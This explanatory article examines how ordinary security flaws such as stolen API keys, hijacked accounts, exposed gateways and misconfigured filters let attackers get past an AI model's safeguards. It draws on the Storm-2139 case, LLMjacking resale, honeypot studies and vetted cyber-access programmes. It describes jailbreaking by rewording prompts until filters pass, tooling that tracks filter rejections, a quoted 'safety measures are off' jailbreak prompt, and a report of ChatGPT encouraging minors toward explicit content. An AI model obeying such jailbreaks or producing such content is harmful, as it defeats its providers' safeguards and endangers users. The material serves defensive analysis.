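# Can ordinary security flaws bypass an AI model's safeguards?

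## The safeguards around a deployed model and the ordinary flaws that reach them

An AI model that serves the public is one part of a larger software system, which also includes the login pages, databases, billing systems and servers that any online service needs. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that its makers set during training. Companies limit what a model says and does by training it to decline certain requests and by adding checks to the surrounding software: standing instructions, content filters, access rules and account monitoring. Both kinds of limit are behavioural safeguards.

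The software around a model can have the same faults as a web shop's, such as a missing login check or a password left in a public file. Security engineers have catalogued these conventional security flaws for decades, and exploiting one takes no knowledge of AI. How a flaw affects a behavioural safeguard depends mostly on where the safeguard runs. A safeguard that runs as ordinary code is about as secure as that code and the machine it runs on. One that the model learned in training is harder to reach because it is stored in the model's weights, which a break-in may leave unchanged.

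### One request, from login to log

Suppose a company runs a study helper for school students using a model it rents from an AI provider. When a student types a question, the company's program sends it to the model and returns the answer.

When the student logs in, authentication checks who is making the request, and authorization checks what that party may do. Authorization becomes a behavioural safeguard when the model's limits depend on who the user is. For example, OpenAI holds its model GPT-6 Astra to stricter rules on eating disorders and self-harm when it believes the user is under 18. Vetted security researchers can also get help that other users can't, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's tests and protections.

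The request next reaches the gateway, software that passes requests from many applications to many model providers. The gateway often holds the company's API keys, the secret strings that prove to a provider which customer is calling. It can also limit which models an application may use and how often. The provider receives the company's key but nothing that identifies the student, unless the company chooses to send an identifier.

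The application also fetches the system prompt and places it before the student's question. The system prompt contains the company's standing instructions, such as to stick to schoolwork and not write the student's essay. It is plain text in a file or database, which is why *Runtime conventional security threats*, a guide from the security standards non-profit OWASP, includes system prompt storage among the places where an ordinary attack can change a model's behaviour.

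A content filter is a classifier separate from the model. A provider can run one on the prompt before the model answers and another on the reply, as Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes. OpenAI uses two stages for biology and cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches either subject, then a slower reasoning model examines the flagged content and blocks high-risk responses.

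The model then either answers or declines. Its learned tendency to decline is called trained refusal, and it acts only at this step. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a search engine or a file system, may have two more checks. Microsoft offers one filter for what an agent is about to send to a tool and another for what the tool returns, both still in preview.

An output filter checks the reply before the student sees it. Finally, the provider may log the exchange to look for patterns of abuse over time. Microsoft watches for recurring content and behaviour that suggest a breach of its code of conduct. OpenAI may respond to an account that crosses a risk threshold with closer review, stricter blocking, or a ban.

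### What sits in the weights

Of all these steps, only the trained refusal is part of the model's weights. The rest are outer safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes the same distinction, listing the company's layers as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that outer safeguards can vary while the model stays the same. Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, and gave Fable additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity.

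Some safeguards don't fall clearly inside or outside the model. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it turns on for accounts it considers higher risk. This behavior is in the model's weights, but ordinary software determines which accounts get it. OpenAI also runs classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes and pause the reply if they detect signs of harmful content. These classifiers are still outer safeguards, because someone could turn them off without changing the weights.

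OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two don't share weaknesses. This helps against deceptive prompts, because the filter may still catch one that gets past the model. Separate training helps much less against a break-in. If the system prompt, the filter and the log are all on the same machine, an attacker who takes over that machine controls all three.

Responsibility for the outer safeguards is also split: the provider runs its filters, and the customer configures its own tools. OpenAI tells developers who build cybersecurity agents to review each tool call themselves, keep their own audit logs, and block an action when the check is unavailable (fail closed) rather than let it through (fail open). The study helper therefore has protections at both the company and the provider, and a flaw at the company may affect only the company's protections.

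### The flaws

Missing authentication means that software performs no identity check where it needs one. MITRE's *CWE-306*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, applies the term to any function that requires a provable identity or "consumes a significant amount of resources". The second condition fits AI models well, since every answer uses computing time. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, points out that if a model server has no login, a stranger can run up its processor bill, copy the models or tamper with them.

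Software with broken authorization may identify a user correctly but fail to enforce that user's permissions. An ordinary account can then open another customer's records or an administrator's page. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* defines "broken access control" in essentially the same way. OWASP (2025) ranks this as the most serious risk to web applications and found it in an average of 3.73% of those tested, based on data from more than 2.8 million applications.

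Database injection happens when a program inserts a user's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text. The most common form, SQL injection, is named after the language of the commands and ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The attacker can read or change records, depending on the permissions of the program's database account.

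Prompt injection, named after older flaws such as SQL injection, occurs when a model reads a document or web page with hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Both attacks cause data to be treated as commands, but programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping the two separate. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper from the security firm NCC Group, traced prompt injection to the lack of any such separation inside current models. Training can greatly reduce the attack's success rate, but it doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail. In OpenAI's tests of injections through outside content, Astra's resistance was 99.79%, compared with 96.23% before.

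A leaked secret is a key or password that has ended up where outsiders can read it, often in public source code. Secrets can also leak through a configuration file that a web server exposes by mistake. Yang and colleagues note that such a file may reveal both an organization's API keys and the addresses of the AI services it uses.

Misconfiguration leaves sound software in an unsafe state, such as a storage area open to anyone or an administrator's console on the public internet. OWASP moved it from fifth place in its 2021 ranking to second in 2025 and called the rise unsurprising, because configuration now controls more and more of what an application does. Content filters, for example, have thresholds that someone has to set.

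Remote code execution lets an outsider run commands of their choice on a server. The intruder can then generally do whatever the server's software can do. Some tools for building AI workflows run code as a normal feature, so a missing login can be enough to let an outsider run commands.

### Four meanings of "bypass"

People describe quite different events by saying that an attacker "bypassed" a model's safeguards.

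Sometimes a safeguard is turned off or loosened in its settings. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, an administrator chooses how severe each kind of harmful content must be before the filter acts. Only customers that Microsoft has approved may choose "off", but an administrator can also loosen the filter through an agent's settings. Rules assigned to an agent fully override those on the underlying model, so a lax setting on the agent applies even if the model's setting is stricter. Anyone who gains permission to change these settings can make the same choices.

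In other cases the safeguard works, but the request reaches the model by a route that avoids it. MITRE's *Authentication Bypass Using an Alternate Path or Channel* defines the classic version, in which a product requires a login on one path but not on another. The catalogue also records a product that enforced its restrictions in the graphical interface but not in the programming interface behind it. An AI service has the same flaw if its web page adds the system prompt and applies the filter, but its model server accepts requests from anyone who finds its address. Coverage can also differ between routes by design. OpenAI runs a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, but does not apply it on the Chat Completions interface, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

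An attacker can also bypass a safeguard that runs correctly but relies on false information, as when it looks up the user's permissions and finds somebody else's. According to MITRE, an attacker who exploits missing authentication generally gains the privilege level of the exposed function, and a stolen account works in much the same way. The level of access can greatly affect what a model will do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits under ordinary access and 92% under the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders. OpenAI therefore includes "compromised trusted identities" among the threats it plans for.

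Finally, a safeguard may detect abuse but block the wrong party. Under the checks that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, a customer organization whose traffic repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model. Customers can avoid this by sending an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them, and they do little for a company whose key has been stolen, because the thief can leave them out. The company can then lose access because of the thief's requests, while the thief needs only another key to continue.

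A jailbreak is input written to make the model do what its refusals or filters should prevent, using argument, role play or disguise. Unlike an attack through an ordinary security flaw, the request arrives through the normal route, under the user's own name, and the checks are all on but wrongly allow it. OWASP illustrates the difference with an example in which a user gradually gets an agent, over eight messages, to try to list files it would have refused to touch at the start. The jailbreak works, but the command returns nothing because a sandbox (a walled-off environment for running code) blocks access outside one directory.

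Defenders find and fix jailbreaks and ordinary security flaws in different ways. Yang and colleagues observe that no pattern-matching rule can decide whether a model is jailbroken. Testers have to attack the model many times and count how often they succeed. By contrast, they can check directly whether a server is open. Requiring a login closes the server but doesn't strengthen the model's refusals, and better refusal training doesn't close the server.

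### One refused request, four positions

Suppose an intruder wants the model behind the study helper to write malicious software, which it would normally refuse to do. How much a break-in helps depends on what it lets the intruder access.

With the company's API key, the intruder can call the provider directly. This bypasses the student login, the gateway and the instruction to stick to schoolwork, because the company applies them before requests reach the provider. The provider's filters and the model's refusals remain, so harmful requests will probably still fail. The key does give the intruder free use of the model under the company's name, along with any permissions the account has. Those permissions are ordinary for a study helper, but a security firm's account might have much more useful ones.

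An intruder with write access to the prompt database can change the standing instructions for every student at once. The model's weights stay the same, and so do the filters unless their settings are in the same database. But the model has learned to rank the system prompt above anything a user types, and Astra followed that ranking in 99.99% of OpenAI's tests. The intruder's request therefore carries more authority, though that alone may not overcome a refusal. The intruder is more likely to succeed with instructions that neither the model nor a filter would recognize as harmful. In one of OWASP's examples, an adversary gets a made-up returns policy into the data that a customer support system shares among its agents, and the agents repeat it to other customers until someone finds it.

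An intruder who controls the server can do more. They can remove the call to the company's filter, stop the log, read keys out of memory and alter replies on their way back. The provider's safeguards still apply if the company rents its model, but if the company runs the model on that same server, only the model's trained refusals remain. OpenAI's jailbreak tests roughly match that situation because they run without the safeguards used in production. On a fixed set of prompts designed to break earlier models, Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An intruder who controls the server can also keep trying without anyone counting the attempts.

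An intruder who copies the weights can run the model on their own machine, without the company or the provider, and so without any login, filter, log or ban. OWASP adds that an attacker can use a stolen copy to search at leisure for inputs that will later work against the original. The copy still has its trained refusals and will at first decline a malicious request much as the original did, but those refusals depend on the weights, which the intruder can now change. Where a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can do the same without breaking in.

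## Stolen API keys and hijacked accounts

In late July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules forbid. The keys gave access to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting out OpenAI's models. Microsoft's investigators concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft sued, and Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the alleged scheme and the safeguards it encountered. Its statements about the defendants are Microsoft's allegations.

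### The case against Storm-2139

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and supplied them to others, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. The complaint names four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed.

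According to Microsoft, the service had two parts. The first was a program that let users without programming skills describe an image in a simple form. The second was a relay server that used a stolen key to send the request to DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, on Azure and then returned the result. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented, and it seeks damages for at least 2,500 separate acts of circumvention.

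Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained all of the keys. It said in a blog post that members collected exposed credentials from public sources, and according to the complaint, thieves use tools that search source code for them. Thieves also take keys in data breaches, and at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data. One defendant also allegedly built a version of the Azure relay for Google's cloud, using what appear to be stolen Google credentials.

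The misuse lasted until at least September 2024. Microsoft says it would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials.

Microsoft filed its original complaint under seal in December 2024, and the court unsealed it the next month, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The legal news service Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), reports that a federal judge in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website it considered instrumental to the scheme. Members of the group then began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender of one email claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the figure without vouching for it. By February 2025 the company was preparing criminal referrals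 in the United States and abroad.

The allegations appear to remain unproven. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's actions against cybercrime with entries up to June 2026, records the seizure of the group's domains but no judgment, settlement or arrest. It does report arrests and prison sentences in other cases. Law360 also shows no outcome in this case.

### What a stolen key carries with it

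An Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and digits, and the service treats whoever sends it as the customer. A thief who has a key can therefore get past one safeguard, Microsoft's restriction of Azure OpenAI to customers who meet its eligibility criteria.

Requests made with a stolen key still go through the provider's filters. Microsoft says Azure's filters grade prompts and results for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step scale from safe to high. By default, another step rewrites every DALL·E prompt to make it safer, for instance where it would depict a public figure. OpenAI had also removed the most explicit images from the model's training data, a limit within the model itself that no customer's key can remove.

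A stolen key also comes with any exceptions the customer has, such as the looser filters that Microsoft allows approved customers. Customers can choose to receive output before the filter finishes checking it, so any warning arrives late. These settings belong to the customer's service, so a thief with such a customer's key would benefit from them without changing anything.

Some customers can also have abuse monitoring turned off. Azure normally stores prompts and results for up to 30 days, and Microsoft's staff can look at the ones its software flags. Customers who handle confidential or regulated data and don't want Microsoft's staff to see it can apply for an exemption if they meet extra criteria. If Microsoft approves, it stores none of their prompts or results. Microsoft allows this because it expects little misuse from those customers, but that expectation no longer makes sense once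 a stranger has the key. Microsoft does not allege that any of the stolen keys came from a customer with looser filters or no monitoring. Its description only shows that two stolen keys for the same model can be worth quite different amounts to a thief.

Where monitoring is on, it measures how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. Once a reviewer confirms a pattern of abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. If the key was stolen, the email goes to the victim, who may first learn of the theft this way, but the person writing the prompts is neither warned nor asked to explain.

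A stolen API key does not give the thief control over the settings. Azure has one interface for sending prompts to a model and another for creating services and deploying models, and Microsoft says its API keys are for the first. Someone who steals an administrator's login to the whole cloud account, though, may be able to start new model services or loosen the filters on existing ones, as far as Microsoft's approval rules allow.

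### Did the theft bypass the guardrails?

Microsoft says in its blog post that the group altered what the AI services could do and made "deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards". The complaint describes something narrower than stolen keys giving access to a version of DALL·E with no filters, though the blog post could easily be read that way.

By Microsoft's account, the filters were on and kept rejecting prompts, and the defendants built their tools to track the rejections. The users' program reported when Azure had refused a prompt for breaking the content policy, and the relay server logged the filter's results whenever no image came back. Neither feature would have had much purpose if the key had switched the filters off. Microsoft alleges that this feedback, together with automated access, let the defendants work out ways around the filters. It also says that four of the users contributed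 "prompt engineering", which here meant jailbreaking the service by rewording requests until it gave the desired result.

Some of the allegations do concern software tricks. The program was designed to try to stop Azure from rewriting the user's prompt. If this worked, it removed one outer safeguard but left the classifiers in place, and the complaint gives no figures on how often it worked. The relay could also redirect Azure's responses, which Azure is supposed to deliver only to the address the customer has specified. That rule protects the customer's account and doesn't affect what the model will draw. Finally, the system could remove the hidden label that marks an image as generated by Azure. This happened after the image had left Azure, and people can also remove such a label from an image they paid for.

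The theft itself only got the attackers past the login, the customer vetting and the billing. The content filters failed to block the images, and they might also have failed if an honest customer had typed the same words. Microsoft reports thousands of successes but not the number of failures, so it is impossible to tell how often the filters failed.

Microsoft alleges that three of the unnamed defendants also used the stolen access, though they did not appear to have made anything that broke the terms of use. They got past authentication the same way the others did, but their access alone produced no forbidden images.

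### Why failed attempts cost the thief so little

Stolen access leaves the filters running but makes them easier to beat, because it lets a person fail more times before having to stop. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one disguised prompt in 200, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries five times has about a 2.5% chance of success, while someone who tries a thousand times against the same filter has a chance above 99%.

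Ordinary users have reasons to stop well before a thousand attempts. They pay for each one, the provider records it under their name, and the provider may ban them. A stolen key weakens all three reasons. The victim pays, and Microsoft alleges that the defendants knew they were draining their victims' balances and devised the scheme partly to avoid having to pay. The provider's records initially point to the victim. A suspension stops the thief only until they get another key, and Microsoft expected the defendants to resume as soon as they had one.

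A relay makes tracing even harder because the provider sees requests coming from the relay, possibly for many people at once, and has to work out who sent each one. If the relay's operator keeps a log, users can also learn from earlier users' rejections.

Monitoring for prohibited content can also reveal stolen API keys. Microsoft noticed prohibited content linked to its customers' keys before it discovered that the keys were stolen. Monitoring works poorly against a thief who requests nothing prohibited, because those requests look like the customer's own. The customer may then learn of the theft from the size of the bill.

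### A market in stolen access

Security companies use the term "LLMjacking" for using stolen credentials to run AI models on someone else's account. The name follows "cryptojacking", in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated.

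Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes a case in which attackers made more than 500,000 calls to a model in less than eight hours, or over 17 calls a second. Losses from cryptojacking tend to build up more slowly, which gives the victim longer to notice.

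Much of this access is for resale. In one incident, a service could offer customers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month because it wasn't paying for the models. A victim company incurred almost $1 million in model costs, equal to roughly 16,000 of those monthly payments.

Google calls these resale gateways "LLM Mixers". They pool stolen keys from many victims behind one address, much as the Storm-2139 relay allegedly did two years earlier. Muncaster reports that criminals in this trade have also begun to specialise, with some breaking in and others making money from the access. A person who buys from a mixer may have stolen nothing and may not know whose account they are using.

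The attackers in Google's cases often had stolen logins, hijacked sessions or tokens that let them into a company's cloud account, rather than only a model key. Some then looked for further credentials and greater permissions. In several incidents, Sugue reports, the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had never used. The victim would have had little reason to set up filters, usage alerts or an abuse contact for those services. One attacker watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing while repeatedly creating and deleting temporary accounts inside the victim's cloud, so cancelling a single key would not have removed the intruder.

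These cases come from investigators, whom companies are most likely to call when the damage is serious, so they show how bad LLMjacking can get but are a poor guide to the typical theft. Google also has a commercial interest, because it sells cloud security. The figures still matter for behavioural safeguards, because a thief with half a million calls could try to get past a filter half a million times, although nothing in the reports suggests that these calls were used that way. The measures Sugue lists include spending caps, quotas for each model and keys that work only with certain models. These limit the bill, but they also limit how many times a thief can try a forbidden request, and on which models, before the key stops working.

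### How thieves find the keys

Several researchers have observed attackers searching for keys by using honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to record what attackers do. A researcher who writes as hrbrmstr stocked decoy servers with files that seemed to contain real credentials for Amazon's cloud. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that one operator using six rented machines took 53 of the files in six days, disguising the requests as visits from well-known AI companies' web crawlers. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried the credentials on Amazon Bedrock, which rents out AI models like Azure OpenAI does.

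Ten seconds is too short for a person to look at what has come in, so the process was almost certainly automatic. A company that deletes a leaked key after an hour is probably too late.

Other attackers use AI agents to search for keys. In November 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence team described a campaign recorded on its honeypot network, MadPot. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the attackers used an open-source AI tool made for automated security testing against AI applications reachable from the internet, including LiteLLM, a gateway, and Dify, a tool for building AI applications. They wanted the keys that those applications use to call model providers. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes the campaign as a search for any exposed gateway that holds keys.

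A break-in at a gateway can give an attacker a company's keys for several providers at once, and gateways can have flaws of their own. Amazon's evidence comes from decoys, so it shows what the attackers were trying to do but not how many real companies they stole from.

*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an intruder stole 29 keys that the software company Comet used for OpenAI and Anthropic. Comet makes Opik, a platform that companies use to test and monitor their AI applications. Opik can have one model grade another's answers, and it needs keys to call the grading model. Between October 24 and 26, 2026, the intruder used a user's key from an inactive account to get into some of Comet's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights, but a flaw in the settings for AI providers gave the intruder access to the 29 keys.

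Comet has not explained exactly how the keys leaked, but its fix makes Opik users re-enter the key whenever they change a provider's address. This suggests that someone could previously change the address, leave the saved key in place, and have Opik send the key to the new address. Hiding the key on the settings page did not help because Opik could still use it.

Comet says the intruder did not touch customers' data or their own provider keys. The company learned of the break-in from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. As in Microsoft's case, the provider saw the problem before the owner of the keys did. Brinsa reports no attempt to get forbidden output with the 29 keys. The incident did compromise a tool that companies install to check whether their AI follows the rules.

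### Forbidden output or free computing

None of these investigations measured what share of stolen access goes to requests that a model or filter would normally block. Each covered only part of the trade, and how investigators found their cases affected what they saw. Microsoft discovered the Storm-2139 thefts because of prohibited images, so its case was bound to involve forbidden output. Mandiant investigates break-ins at companies, which are likely to notice an enormous bill, so its cases will tend to involve heavy use of any kind.

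Even in Microsoft's case, the same stolen service attracted customers with different motives. Of the seven unnamed users in the complaint, four allegedly made harmful images and three apparently did not. Microsoft also alleges that saving money was part of the reason for the scheme. Seven people are far too few to estimate how common each kind of customer is across the trade.

The November findings suggest a financial motive. Muncaster quotes Google's view that the ultimate aim of LLMjacking is to profit from the models and take over computing resources. The resale price is consistent with this, since unlimited use of an advanced model for $60 a month is a bargain for someone with ordinary work to do. The operator whom hrbrmstr observed went straight to the cheapest model on Bedrock, which is an odd choice for someone who wants a powerful model's help with something forbidden, but a reasonable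 one for checking that a key works without running up a noticeable charge.

The largest count comes from a different sort of decoy, the 14 fake model servers described in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026). The servers appeared to be open to anyone by mistake. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, ran them to gather data. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses. Fewer than 700 of those addresses, about 6%, asked a model to generate anything. Around three quarters of the requests checked what was available, such as which models a server had.

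One of the prompts that Lenhard quotes was clearly a jailbreak attempt. It told the model that all its safety measures were permanently off and asked only for a set phrase in reply. The sender was apparently testing whether the jailbreak worked before asking for anything else. At least one visitor, then, wanted unrestricted output, but most were listing what they could use or sell. These servers had no keys to steal, and open servers may attract different people than stolen accounts do, so we can't assume that the 6% figure also applies to LLMjacking.

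On this evidence, resellers appear to deal mainly in cheap computing, with forbidden output a smaller part of the business, of unknown size. The distinction matters less to a reseller than to a safety team, because a mixer earns the same from a customer who wants help with homework as from one trying to beat a filter, and gives both the same cheap, anonymous attempts. According to Sugue, some buyers are themselves attackers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warned that stolen access could feed "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". An attacker who pays $60 a month for a model may be refused malicious code but may still get help translating an email or tidying up a script.

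## Safeguards that depend on who the user is

AI companies now base some safeguards on who the user is. They release some models only to selected organizations. Other models are open to everyone but refuse fewer requests from vetted security staff, or more from children. Outside evaluators may get a version with its safeguards loosened or removed.

In all of these cases the login is part of the safeguard. Someone who gets into a vetted account doesn't need a jailbreak, because the provider wants the model to help that account. The same applies to the accounts of Microsoft customers approved for looser filters. The effect is clearest in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has measured it.

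### How OpenAI vets cyber defenders

OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) and now calls it Daybreak. It has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, reviewing code and responding to break-ins, and individual adults can apply. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks on systems and research into new vulnerabilities, and only organizations can currently apply. When a company applies, an outside firm may first verify the business, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains, and OpenAI then runs its own eligibility checks.

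When OpenAI introduced the two levels in August, each loosened a different kind of safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the filters that screened cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, but didn't change Sol's trained refusals. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested ordinary, Blue and Red access on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

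An identity check can fail without much harm if the model still refuses. A thief with a stolen Blue account would have gained almost nothing on the requests in this test, even with the filters off, while a thief with a Red account would have got nearly everything. Blue does help with more routine security work that the filters block by mistake, but the test didn't cover that.

Blue lowers refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra generally treats Blue users like anyone else and lowers refusals only for Red users. Access is strictest for GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, which even Red users need separate approval to use. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model to a small number of customers because it was concerned that the model could greatly strengthen attacks. GPT-6 Cyber turned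 948 Linux vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, up from High for its previous cyber model.

After approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also come from an internet address on an approved list, so a stolen API key won't work from other addresses. An intruder inside the customer's network might still pass this check.

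Approved users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access to customers. Some filters and trained refusals remain. In May, Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* listed credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems among the things OpenAI still blocked for vetted users. But the model often has no way to check whether a user has permission. A request to test a company's server looks much the same whether it comes from the company's security team or from someone who has stolen the team's login.

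### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic reorganized its own programme in October 2026, and its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Defense Access is open to individuals and organizations and covers malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's consent. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each new organization together with the US government. The two higher tiers are for organizations only, with a limit of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access.

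Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence that they do red-team work, such as security certifications, an accreditation or published research. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though it is running late on Red Team applications.

The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards, and those for biology stay the same in every tier. No tier permits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage or election interference, and a user who states a malicious purpose should get no help in any tier. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, although some organizations are exempt.

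Anthropic also sets rules for how members log in. Until December 15, 2026, Defense users may have API keys only if the keys expire within seven days. After that, they may have none. In Anthropic's developer console, the higher tiers already require customers to turn keys off. Anthropic recommends having programs prove their identity each time to receive a short-lived credential, which leaves no permanent key for a group like Storm-2139 to find. The rules help less against someone who controls an employee's computer. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organization, so the intruder doesn't need to find a member of the security team.

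Honest customers can also be a risk, in ways that password rules don't help with. Another October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons to reject an organization, including the chance that its access "could be compelled" or that somebody could divert the model's capabilities.

### The unauthorized access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organizations would get access. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement.

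The group gained access by ordinary methods. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's account, mentions one person's access as a third-party contractor for Anthropic, search tools common among security researchers, and outside information. Tom's Hardware traces some of the group's knowledge to a data breach. According to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026), the group also made an "educated guess" about where Anthropic hosted the model, based on how the company names its other models' addresses.

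The Next Web reports that the forum was a Discord channel for people who gather intelligence on unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026) describes the contractor as a member of the group, but Tom's Hardware says the contractor's employee gave colleagues access to the model, so it is not entirely clear how the others got access.

The unauthorized users used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to the account relayed in Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They supported their story with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The demonstration is good evidence that they could reach the model, but the claim about how they used it rests mainly on the word of one unnamed person.

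Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of activity beyond that vendor.

This breach was minor by the usual security measures, with no reports of stolen customer data or damaged systems, but it was more serious as a failure of a behavioural safeguard. Anthropic had decided that the public shouldn't have this model's help, and it enforced that decision by controlling who could log in. The group got past that control without persuading the model of anything. Whatever refusals Mythos had were presumably still in place, but a group that stayed away from cybersecurity would have had little reason to test them.

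### Test versions without safeguards

To find out how much harm a model could do, evaluators have to test it with its safeguards loosened or off. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the safeguards worked. Developers therefore sometimes test a version that they wouldn't give to most customers, or share it with outside evaluators. For example, OpenAI provided GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could study its cyber capabilities and safeguards.

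A version of the model that an evaluator can use without filters is an obvious target. A thief who logs in to it has no filter to bypass and doesn't have to copy the weights or find computers to run them. The developer can close the account once it notices the intrusion, but it can't take back stolen weights. But this version is only as secure as the evaluator's accounts, and a thief could still use a test account that nobody closed when the testing ended.

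There is little public evidence about thefts of this kind. The Mythos case comes closest, since Anthropic had released the model to its partners for testing. But Mythos was a restricted model, not one with its safeguards removed.

### Failures with no attacker

Safeguards based on identity can also fail when nobody is trying to break them. In April 2025, reporters at the news site TechCrunch opened ChatGPT accounts with registered ages from 13 to 17 and asked it to talk dirty. It refused only once, according to Preston and Lawler (2025), in *Openai Archive*. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is fixing a ‘bug’ that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations* (2025) describes how ChatGPT wrote graphic erotica for these accounts and in some cases encouraged the user to ask for something more explicit.

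OpenAI confirmed the finding, blamed a bug and said it was putting a fix in place. It also told the news site Mashable that its policies don't allow such responses (*OpenAI is fixing a bug that may have let kids talk dirty*, 2025).

The testers' accounts were registered to minors, so the service had the information it needed to apply the rule, but it didn't. The testers hadn't stolen a login, disguised what they wanted, or lied to seem older. If "bug" meant that a program failed to pass the user's age to the model, this was broken authorization, which is a conventional security flaw. But "bug" could also mean that the model had learned to be too permissive with everyone, which is not.

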